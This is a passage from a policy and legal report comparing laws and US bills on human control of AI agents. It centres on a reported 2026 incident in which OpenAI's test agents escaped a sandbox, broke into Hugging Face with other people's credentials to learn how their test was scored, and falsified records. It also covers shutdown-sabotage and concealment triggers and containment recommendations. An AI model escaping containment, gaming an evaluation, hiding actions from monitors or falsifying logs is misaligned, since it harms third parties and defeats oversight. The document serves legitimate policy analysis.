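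The report would probably not have warned Hugging Face, because the law does not require anyone to tell the victim. Developers have to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. They submit the report confidentially through Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, along with their summaries of internal risks. Cal OES may pass a report to other authorities. From 2027, the public will receive an anonymised annual summary.

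The narrow scope was deliberate. A California Assembly committee records that amendments limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Arnold and Llerena object that the government needs to learn about dangerous behaviour before it hurts anyone. They would still require reports of loss of control and deception, but would add any incident that is unexpected, reveals advanced capabilities in a dangerous field or exposes a security failure. They see no need for a high threshold, since such a report would be a small burden on a company.

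In August, OpenAI proposed strengthening SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also supported stronger protections against models that get around a developer's own security. The proposed monitoring would have been directly relevant to the Hugging Face attack. It would also add a specific form of required control to SB 53, which is now mainly a disclosure law.

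SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Those definitions determine which companies the law binds. The review does not have to consider which incidents those companies must report. It is narrower than the governor's office suggested when it responded to criticism by telling Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

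### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. Large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. Arnold and Llerena note that New York and Illinois define "critical safety incident" exactly as California does, so the July intrusion would have raised the same doubts in all three states about whether it qualified.

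The Illinois law, SB 315, also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. An outside audit could reveal more than such a report, because an auditor can check whether a company keeps the commitments in its framework. Mission Local points out that SB 53 does not require audits. An audit would not in itself require better safeguards, and if a framework does not commit the company to shutting down agents that leave a sandbox, the auditor may have nothing to test on that point. Arnold and Llerena also criticise limits in some state laws on sharing companies' assessments of their internal use, arguing that information about national security is little use "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

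California's SB 813, as proposed in 2025, would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers' safety practices. Certification would be voluntary and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, also in California, would create a state register of AI auditors, with rules to keep them independent of the companies they audit. A certifier could insist on a working off-switch, but neither bill would directly require developers to have one.

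Three lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois seem to agree that disclosure is not enough. On 4 September 2026 the three, who include SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, called on the leading AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

### South Korea, China and Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Article 34 requires companies that provide "high-impact" AI to adopt a risk management plan, take measures to protect users, and have people manage and supervise the AI. High-impact uses include health care, energy, hiring and loan assessment. The approach is much like the EU's, with less detail about what the supervisors must be able to do, but it already applies. A booking agent would again fall outside the requirement.

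The Korean law also has a rule for the largest models, with a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's life, and must have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. This duty to respond is closer to a duty of control than anything in SB 53, which mainly requires developers to describe how they would respond. However, the Korean rule does not specify that the response must include stopping the model.

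China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, were written for chatbots but can also cover agents that a company offers to the public. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. If a user is breaking the law with the service, the provider must act, for example by restricting or suspending that user's access. A provider therefore needs a practical way to intervene, though the rules are mainly meant to control content and users. The measures exclude research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they would not cover an internal test like OpenAI's.

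Singapore's agent framework deals with human control more directly than any of these laws. Its recommendations on permissions, approval and shutdown apply to ordinary business agents as well as high-risk ones. The framework is voluntary, but a court might treat it as evidence of what a careful operator would have done.

In the table, "through its model" means that the duty falls on the developer of the model that the agent runs on.

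| Law or framework | Must people be able to intervene? | What must companies disclose or have checked? | Does it reach a general-purpose agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Yes; overseers must be able to override and stop the system, and operators must suspend risky use | Risks and serious incidents, to the provider and authorities | Only in a high-risk use or product |
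| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, for some significant automated decisions | Other GDPR articles require information about such decisions | If it makes such decisions about people |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | Not by a specified method; developers must mitigate systemic risks, including loss of control | Serious incidents and risk assessments | Through its model |
| California, SB 53 | No, unless a large developer's own framework promises it | Safety framework, critical incidents and internal-risk summaries | Through its model |
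| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No, unless the developer's own framework promises it | Safety framework and critical incidents | Through its model |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No general duty | Critical incidents | Through its model |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 (as proposed in 2025) | No | Voluntary certification; registration of auditors | Only if its developer seeks certification or an audit |
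| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Yes, for high-impact uses; developers of the largest models must be able to respond to incidents | Risk management measures | In a high-impact use, or through its model |
| China, 2023 generative AI measures | Partly; providers must stop illegal content and act against unlawful users | Illegal content, to the authorities | If a company offers it to the public in China |
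| Singapore, agent framework | Recommended only | Nothing compulsory | Yes, but voluntary |

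## What would the pending US federal proposals on human control require?

The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models, and would let the federal government order a shutdown. Other proposals would ban AI that improves itself, set standards for tracking agents on an organisation's network, or require outside audits of developers. None had become law by December 2026, and the White House prefers voluntary commitments. The Kill Switch Act mainly concerns models that customers already use, but the worst intrusions of 2026 happened during companies' own tests.

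### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion. They cited the intrusion as an example of the danger, but they had already drafted the bill. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

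The draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines an AI system as "covered technology" if developing it took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Because the threshold uses market prices, a developer with its own data centres can't avoid coverage by showing that it paid less. The bill applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that run or offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

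The revenue test may leave a gap because it counts only revenue from the covered technology, whereas California's SB 53 counts all of a developer's revenue. If the bill is read literally, a company's newest and most capable model could escape it for months, because a model released this spring earned nothing last year. A court might avoid that result by treating a company's successive models as one technology. The Department of Homeland Security could also close the gap, because the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days and every year after that. Those updates could also change the two dollar figures.

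### What the company must be able to do

Homeland Security would have 90 days to issue rules requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department identifies as risky;
- shut the system down.

The department must also consider requiring finer controls, such as slowing the model, cutting its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. Anadolu Agency says companies would have to keep several of these abilities, but the bill lets the department decide whether to require them. Finer controls matter because a company that can only switch everything off may hesitate to do so if hospitals or power companies depend on its model. The bill requires the department to consider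 the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

The department would have 90 days to require that systems can be shut down but 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to do it, so the requirement could come before the standards.

The bill also doesn't require a company to use these abilities unless the government orders it to. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, an operator that has reason to think a high-risk system is dangerous must suspend it without waiting for an order.

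### What would trigger an order

The government could issue an order only after a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
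- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The examples of loss of control include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, and gaining unauthorised access to the model's own weights.

Only the second kind requires any harm, and its thresholds are far below those in SB 53. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes the power as applying to systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill's text is broader, because an agent that hides one harmless action from its monitor meets the definition.

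The loss-of-control definition could cover trivial failures. If a traveller's booking agent starts collecting loyalty points instead of looking for the lowest fare, it is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The bill's examples suggest that Congress has more serious failures in mind, but the bill introduces them with "including", so they don't limit the definition. A developer would have 15 days to report every covered incident it became aware of, so a cautious developer might send the government reports of thousands of minor incidents.

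### One incident, step by step

Suppose a model cost $300 million in computing power and earned its developer $2 billion last year. A power company uses an agent built on the model to schedule repairs. On 1 March, an engineer tells the agent to postpone work on a substation. The agent goes ahead anyway and stops reporting its actions to the monitoring system. No one loses power, but this is still a covered incident because the agent disobeyed an instruction in critical infrastructure and concealed its actions.

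The power company alerts the developer the same day. The developer can suspend the account immediately. It has until 16 March to report the incident and does so on 3 March. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that would run the scheme, looks into the incident. The Homeland Security secretary must also consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

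Any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. On 5 March the secretary orders the developer to stop the model from controlling equipment at any power company and to move those companies to an earlier version. Shutting the model down for every customer would be hard to justify when only one agent has misbehaved.

The developer carries out the order itself, since the bill gives officials no way to switch off the system directly. As soon as practicable, the developer must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn the affected operators and users where it can, and confirm to the secretary that it has complied. Officials then check its compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's data, and the secretary reports to Congress.

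If the developer considers the order too broad, it has until 7 March to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it must obey in the meantime. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The developer can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order until 4 May. Defying the order could cost it up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations.

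The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for lifting one. If the developer fixes the model in June, it can no longer petition or go to court under the bill, and must rely on the department to withdraw the order.

### Would it have covered the Hugging Face attack?

The attack by OpenAI's agents would probably not count as a covered incident, although the bill is unclear. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured test. Anadolu Agency concludes that the attack was a warning of what could happen elsewhere and might not itself have triggered the law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) treats the question as open.

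The government's best argument would be that the exemption ended when the agents left the sandbox, because the definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's. OpenAI could answer that the phrase "other structured testing" contains no such condition, and that the agents attacked Hugging Face because of the test. The government's reading seems more sensible, since a test that escapes its environment endangers outsiders as much as any other incident. Congress could remove the doubt by exempting a test only while it stays within its intended environment.

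The bill's coverage is also uncertain because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not offered to customers. The bill might more readily cover the misuse of Hugging Face accounts on 26 May, since those agents were doing research work, but only if it covers the model they used.

Even if the bill had applied, an order would have come too late. OpenAI already had the means to stop its agents, but it did not notice in time that it needed to. The bill does not require companies to monitor their models, so it would do little about that failure.

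### The case for and against a kill switch

Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that the government needs clear authority and a clear process to shut down dangerous models. The bill's backers include the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*.

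The government has already restricted advanced models without such a law, which strengthens the argument about process. In announcing the bill, its sponsors noted that the Commerce Department had used export controls to limit access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The bill would at least define triggers, require proportionality and create a right to go to court, but it would leave the government's other powers in place.

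Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, thinks the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law quickly enough against a cyber intrusion. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that officials are more likely to misuse the power, and that companies may meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. The July attack supports his point about speed. His worry about misuse has some basis in the bill's text, since a minor act of concealment is enough to trigger the power, although the order must be proportionate. His worry about competition is harder to assess, because companies can still do more than the law requires, and customers may value it.

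A shutdown order could also cut off customers abroad. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) mentions a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. Diplomats would find that harder if the bill passed.

### Khanna's ban on self-improving AI

Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, announced the Human Control Over AI Act on 28 September 2026. It is unclear whether he has introduced it since. The public accounts are based on a summary he gave to CNBC. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes that summary without having seen the bill.

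The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, where each version helps to build a more capable one. It would also ban models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. That agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, place independent auditors inside every leading laboratory, and set standards for sandboxes, kill switches and air gaps, which physically separate a computer from outside networks.

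The summary contains no separate rules for agents, so it offers little to a booking company that wants to control one. But it does call for controls to stop models from escaping laboratories and roaming the internet, and these would cover the kind of testing that the Kill Switch Act seems to exempt.

Employees would face criminal penalties if they disabled safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. If the bill's definition of safeguards included product filters like those that OpenAI switched off in July, an engineer could commit a crime by switching them off for an ordinary safety test, even in a perfectly sealed environment. The bill would need an exception for tests that the agency had approved.

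Khanna's main reason for the ban is the danger of losing control. He describes self-improving AI as "AI that can train itself" in IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, and wants to act before companies can build it. An off-switch in today's model is less useful if the model can design a successor without one. Deciding when a model is training itself is difficult. One laboratory might have a model write the training code and a person approve each run. Another might have the person approve a month of runs at once. Both could claim that people are still doing the training.

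A national ban might also let China take the lead in AI. Khanna wants an enforceable treaty with China, and argues that self-improving AI is an even bigger risk there because Chinese society is more closed. If he is right, China has its own reasons to agree to a treaty, but inspectors would still need a way to verify what happens inside each country's laboratories.

Khanna also supports a broader bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules. According to the Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases.

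### Finding the agents on a network

The Stop Rogue AI Act addresses the risk that an organisation may not know which agents are running on its computers. An employee may have started one, or a supplier may have included one in its software. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, are sponsoring the bill.

The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to publish standards. According to Josh Gottheimer's office, in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), they would help organisations to:

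- keep a continuous inventory of every agent on their systems;
- verify who built and operates each one, without relying on the supplier's word;
- monitor agents in real time for data theft, behaviour outside their limits, and prompt injection, which means hidden instructions that hijack an agent;
- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access at any time.

*Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the standards would also cover tamper-proof logs. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. The main exception is federal contractors, which would have to meet them when bidding for new work. Federal agencies would also have to apply them to their own agents.

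Tamper-proof logs would make it harder for agents to falsify their records, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July. An inventory would have helped OpenAI less, since it knew it was running the agents. A booking company could use all these measures to see what its agent was doing and cut off the agent's access to a customer's account.

In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, Gottheimer compares the bill to requiring a licence plate on a car, which lets the police or another driver find out who is responsible. The comparison works for agents whose makers cooperate, but an intruder won't register its agent. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face with other people's credentials, which made them look like legitimate users.

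The cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, the internet companies GoDaddy and Infoblox, and two AI policy groups support the bill. Some of the companies could benefit commercially. Infoblox, for example, sells services based on the internet's domain name system and praises the bill for promoting discovery standards built on that system. Lawler presents the bill as an alternative to slowing AI down: "A pause is not a safeguard." Compliance would be voluntary, so the bill is less likely than a ban to hold back American companies, but a careless operator could ignore it.

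It is unclear whether the bill has been formally introduced. Gottheimer's office says it was introduced on 9 September, but a week later WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed it among bills that lawmakers had announced but not formally introduced.

### The Great American AI Act and state law

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. They split it into separate bills to avoid sending a single bill through as many as eight committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The rules for the most powerful models went into another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on the same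 day as the Kill Switch Act.

Developers of frontier models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and undergo review by independent organisations. If a company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its AI development. Unlike an order under the Kill Switch Act, such an order could come before anything had gone wrong and could apply to work inside a laboratory. But the July attack might not have been serious enough to justify one, given that California officials decided it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

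The draft would also have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models. The ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalise" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still have regulated how people use AI and enforced their general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws. California's unfair competition claim against OpenAI would therefore probably have survived, but the reporting duties in SB 53 might not have.

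Supporters of a single national rule want to spare developers from following up to 50 different state rules. Critics object that a weak federal law could override stronger state protections. Lieu accepts that federal law can displace state law once Congress sets a reasonable standard, but he told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a bill that made the federal standard a ceiling.

Trahan has since moved towards his position. On 19 November she published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Under that approach, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents if the federal deadline were longer. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that she had not yet published the bill itself.

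### The White House alternative

President Trump argued in September that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies, and that restrictions could help China, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. His argument about existing criminal law is weak for agents, because the federal hacking statute probably doesn't cover an intrusion that nobody intended. Competition with China is a stronger objection, though more to a ban on research than to a duty to keep secure logs.

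The administration has relied on voluntary arrangements. Trump's executive order of 2 June told agencies to set up a scheme in which developers could let the government examine a frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly bars using the scheme to require licences or advance approval, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains.

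On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. Trump told reporters that day that the companies would be "policing each other" and would not risk their own survival by letting something go wrong. House Speaker Mike Johnson also hoped that any safeguards would be voluntary. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* reports that he had argued earlier that Congress was less qualified than the developers to understand the technology.

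Companies have strong reasons to avoid a disaster, and outside auditors could find problems that staff missed. But a company doesn't bear all the harm its agents cause, and OpenAI restarted its tests in July despite the risk to its reputation. Ten House members from both parties wrote on 15 September that the country could not rely on risky testing and on companies choosing which incidents to report.

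The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

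### What each proposal controls

A law can apply to the model, the agent's actions, the research process or the company, and that choice determines who has to act when something goes wrong. If the booking agent starts guessing passwords, a developer with a kill switch can cut off the booking company's account. The booking company can stop the agent sooner if it follows the standards in the Stop Rogue AI Act, because it can see each action. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would let the traveller revoke the agent's permission. An audit of the developer would not stop the agent at the time, but it might reveal that the developer had never tested the agent on login pages.

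| Proposal | What it mainly controls | Main requirement | Would it have applied to OpenAI's July test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The model, once customers use it | Ability to stop the model; compliance with federal orders | Probably not, because of the exemption for testing |
| Human Control Over AI Act, as summarised | The research process | No self-improving AI without approval; licences for training and deployment | Probably, through its rules on containment |
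| Stop Rogue AI Act, as described by its sponsors | The agent's actions | Inventories, identity checks, secure logs and revocable access | Only if OpenAI adopted the standards or had to follow them as a contractor |
| FRONTIER Act | The company and its development work | Risk plans, incident reports and outside review | Probably, but suspension requires an imminent catastrophic risk |
| American AI Security Act | The model before release | Review by the NSA | Probably not, because most agents used a model that OpenAI did not plan to release |
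| White House accord | The company | Internal controls and an outside auditor | No legal duty |

The AI Agent Accountability Act, Hawley and Murphy's liability bill, would instead punish some failures of control after an agent has caused hacking damage.

### What happens when this Congress ends

Like the two liability bills, these bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they pass. The Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu said earlier that month that Congress could pass it before the session ended. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November. He said in September that the House could combine the parts of his package into one bill and vote on it in December.

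The bills may have a better chance in the House from January, when Democrats take control and Lieu joins their leadership. He is drafting another bill, on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, which would also let states set stricter rules. Any of these bills would still have to pass the Senate, and Trump could veto it.

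## How do control duties fit with hacking and cybersecurity law?

A law on human control could help the victim of an agent's break-in win a civil claim, because courts can treat the breach of a safety rule as negligence. It would help a prosecutor much less, since the federal hacking statute would still require proof that somebody intended the access. The two bodies of law can also conflict. A company may have to report facts that could help convict it, and the EU requires some developers to run the kind of test from which OpenAI's agents escaped. Existing cybersecurity rules also leave a gap, because they mostly require companies to protect their own systems and products, not strangers who might be harmed by their agents.

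### When breaking a rule counts as negligence

Suppose a state requires companies to be able to stop any agent within five minutes, and a booking company ignores the law. Its agent gets into an airline's staff portal. An employee notices ten minutes later but can't stop the agent for nearly four hours. In an ordinary negligence claim, the airline would have to prove that a careful company would have installed an off-switch. Under the doctrine of *negligence per se*, the airline can use the state's law to prove that.

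Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a company that breaks a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute is designed to prevent the type of accident that happened and the victim belongs to the class of people it protects. Most states follow this rule. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, only presumes negligence, and a company can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

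The airline would also have to prove that the breach caused its loss. The missing switch did not cause the agent's entry into the portal, so the airline could recover only losses from what the agent did after about 2.15, when a law-abiding company would have stopped it. A shutdown law would have helped Hugging Face even less, because nobody at OpenAI noticed the July attack in time. A duty to monitor agents would have fitted the facts much better.

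A claim can also fail if the statute was meant to prevent a different kind of harm. In *Gorris v. Scott*, an English case from 1874, a shipowner had not provided the pens that the law required for animals on board, and the sea washed the claimant's sheep away. The claim failed because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading. California's SB 53 deals with catastrophes, such as an incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage, so a court might decide that the legislature didn't intend it to protect a company from an ordinary break-in.

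SB 53 also lets each large developer write its own safety framework and then requires the developer to follow it. If breaking the framework were negligence per se, a company that had promised to seal off every test would be easier to sue than a rival that had made no such promise. A court could avoid that result by treating the promise as evidence of what careful developers do and holding the rival to the same standard.

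The Restatement excuses a company that took reasonable care in trying to comply. If a containment law had existed in July, OpenAI would probably rely on this excuse, because it had repaired the flaws it found. The Restatement also excuses a company when obeying the law would be more dangerous than breaking it, which might be the case if abruptly stopping an agent would also stop hospital equipment.

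Some states restrict the doctrine further. Goff, an insurance lawyer, cites *Manley v. MGM Resorts* (2024), in which a federal court in Nevada held that breaching an administrative regulation can't support negligence per se. That could weaken claims based on the AI Kill Switch Act, the pending federal bill, because it leaves the detailed requirements to regulations. The doctrine also establishes only carelessness, so a court could still reject Hugging Face's claim on the ground that its losses were purely financial.

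### What a breach would show about knowledge

In a criminal case, a control law would make it easier to prove that someone was aware of a risk. If the law requires a monthly test of the off-switch, and a manager signs a form recording that the switch failed, she can't claim she thought it worked. Alston & Bird expects such evidence to affect how a court sees an operator's state of mind. Its examples include ignoring warnings, disabling safety controls and knowingly giving an agent excessive permissions.

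Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, made a similar point to the Los Angeles Times. He compared a developer to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner didn't want the tiger to hurt anyone, but knew that it could. That describes recklessness well. Proof of recklessness would help Hugging Face in a civil claim, but it wouldn't be enough under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which requires intentional access.

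Breaking a control law rarely shows that intention. A company that switches off a compulsory monitoring system may just want to save money. Prosecutors could make more use of control duties if Congress also changed the hacking offences, as Senators Hawley and Murphy propose in the AI Agent Accountability Act. Their bill would punish developers that lack "reasonable safeguards", and a jury could use the control law to decide which safeguards were reasonable.

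Compulsory logs could be more useful as evidence than the breach of a control duty. A federal court can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the party that lost them, but only if that party should have preserved them and meant to deprive its opponent of them. This rule doesn't help a victim when the company never recorded anything. A duty to keep logs would create that evidence, which might also clear a careful company. To prove what anyone knew, though, a prosecutor would also have to show that somebody read the logs in time.

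### Does obeying the rules protect a company?

According to *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (Geistfeld, 2014), lawyers in the United States use three doctrines to work out how a statute affects a civil claim. Negligence per se helps the victim, the regulatory compliance defence helps a company that followed the rules, and pre-emption removes the claim when federal law displaces state law. Geistfeld notes that many scholars find these doctrines muddled, and he blames this on a mistaken focus on each statute's purpose.

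American courts usually treat compliance with a statute as evidence of care, not as a complete defence, because the statute sets a minimum. If the booking company had a working off-switch but ignored six alerts before using it, the airline could still win. Compliance would help more against a charge of recklessness. A company that followed a detailed official standard for containing agents could argue that any risk it took was justified.

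Legislatures can reward compliance more than this. California's SB 813, as proposed, would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. If the certifier's standards were low, victims could be worse off than without any control law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI laboratories were asking for a "liability exemption", which he opposed. The Los Angeles Times predicts a fight like the one over Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

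### Reporting an intrusion without confessing to a crime

People in the United States can refuse to incriminate themselves, but the Supreme Court has held since 1906 that corporations cannot. A corporate developer therefore can't withhold a compulsory incident report because it fears prosecution. An employee might have a better argument for refusing. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Court did uphold a law that made drivers stop after an accident and identify themselves, even though this might help convict them. But a report on an escaped agent could reveal who approved the test and which warnings they had seen, which is much more incriminating than a name and address.

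The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require many companies in important industries to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but as a compromise, Congress limited how those reports can be used. Under the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, nobody can use such a report as evidence in court or obtain it through a lawsuit. Governments also generally can't take regulatory action against the company using information they obtained only from the report.

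However, officials may use the report to investigate and prosecute crimes arising from the incident, and the company's ordinary logs and emails remain available as evidence. A prosecutor could therefore learn from the report which logs to demand, and then show those logs to a jury. This matters much more to a developer whose own agents carried out the attack than to a hospital that criminals have attacked.

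CIRCIA's compromise seems better than giving such a developer full immunity for anything it reports, as long as the penalty for concealing an intrusion is large enough to deter concealment. If Congress granted full immunity, a reckless company could escape punishment by reporting before anyone else found out.

Arnold and Llerena worry that if a company has to disclose only what it finds in its own risk assessments, and no law says how thorough they must be, it has a reason to do them badly or not at all. They propose setting minimum requirements for assessments and letting companies submit anonymous, combined reports. For emergencies, they suggest a short notice first and the details later. Anonymous reports could help officials spot trends, but they wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, which needed to know whose agents were in its systems.

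### Can a security test excuse a break-in?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to test their most capable models, and fully testing a model's hacking ability means turning off some filters. Complying with a safety law can therefore lead a company to run a test that makes an intrusion more likely.

The Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research might seem to solve this problem. Johnson reports that Leonard Bailey, the former official who would not bring a CFAA charge over the 2026 attacks, helped develop it. The policy protects people such as a researcher who finds a flaw in an airline's login page, checks it without looking at anyone's bookings, and tells the airline. Under it, prosecutors should decline the case if her conduct was good-faith research and she intended it to be.

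OpenAI would struggle to show that the July attack met any part of the policy's definition of good-faith research. The agents entered Hugging Face mainly to find out how their own test was scored, not to examine a security flaw. Good-faith research must also be "designed to avoid any harm", and although OpenAI had built sandboxes, it had turned off filters and restarted the tests soon after an earlier break-out. The test also wasn't meant to make websites like Hugging Face safer.

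A more basic problem is that the policy addresses deliberate access. If nobody at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face, there is probably no CFAA offence to excuse. If somebody did, a claim that the test was designed to avoid harm would be hard to believe. The policy therefore gives a developer little protection when it would most want it. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a victim from suing.

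Proposals to extend such protection have focused on security researchers. HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) asked the Justice Department to protect independent researchers who test AI models in good faith. That would protect a researcher who probes OpenAI's model, but not OpenAI when its model attacks someone else. A British plan is narrower still, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026) by the security research group disclose.io. It would cover only British nationals with a chartered accreditation, about 300 of the country's 69,600 cybersecurity professionals. They would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw and could not use automated tools, which would rule out agents.

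Many companies invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems within published limits, and ask anyone who reports a flaw whether they had permission to test the system. If an agent had permission to test one system but got into a stranger's, the answer is legally no, because permission to test one computer doesn't extend to someone else's, though *Policy Pulse* argues that the question has no correct answer in this case. It is harder to decide who should be held responsible for the agent's mistake.

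A better exception would protect the decision to run a dangerous test if the developer contained the test properly. *Policy Pulse* describes July recommendations from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, that test environments have no outgoing connections and no working credentials for live systems. The group also recommends that developers treat the model as an insider capable of attacking them, and monitor whole sequences of actions, because an escape can consist of steps that look harmless individually. OpenAI's July test would have failed the first condition because its package store could reach the internet. A developer that met all the conditions could reasonably expect protection from prosecution, though it should still pay for any damage.

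### Who is responsible under cybersecurity law?

The EU's NIS2 Directive mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, transport and digital services. These organisations must manage the risks to the networks and systems they use. If an incident seriously affects their services, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. If a developer's agent breaks into a hospital's systems and seriously disrupts its services, the hospital has to report it. The developer has to report it only if the directive also covers the developer and the incident seriously affected the developer's own services.

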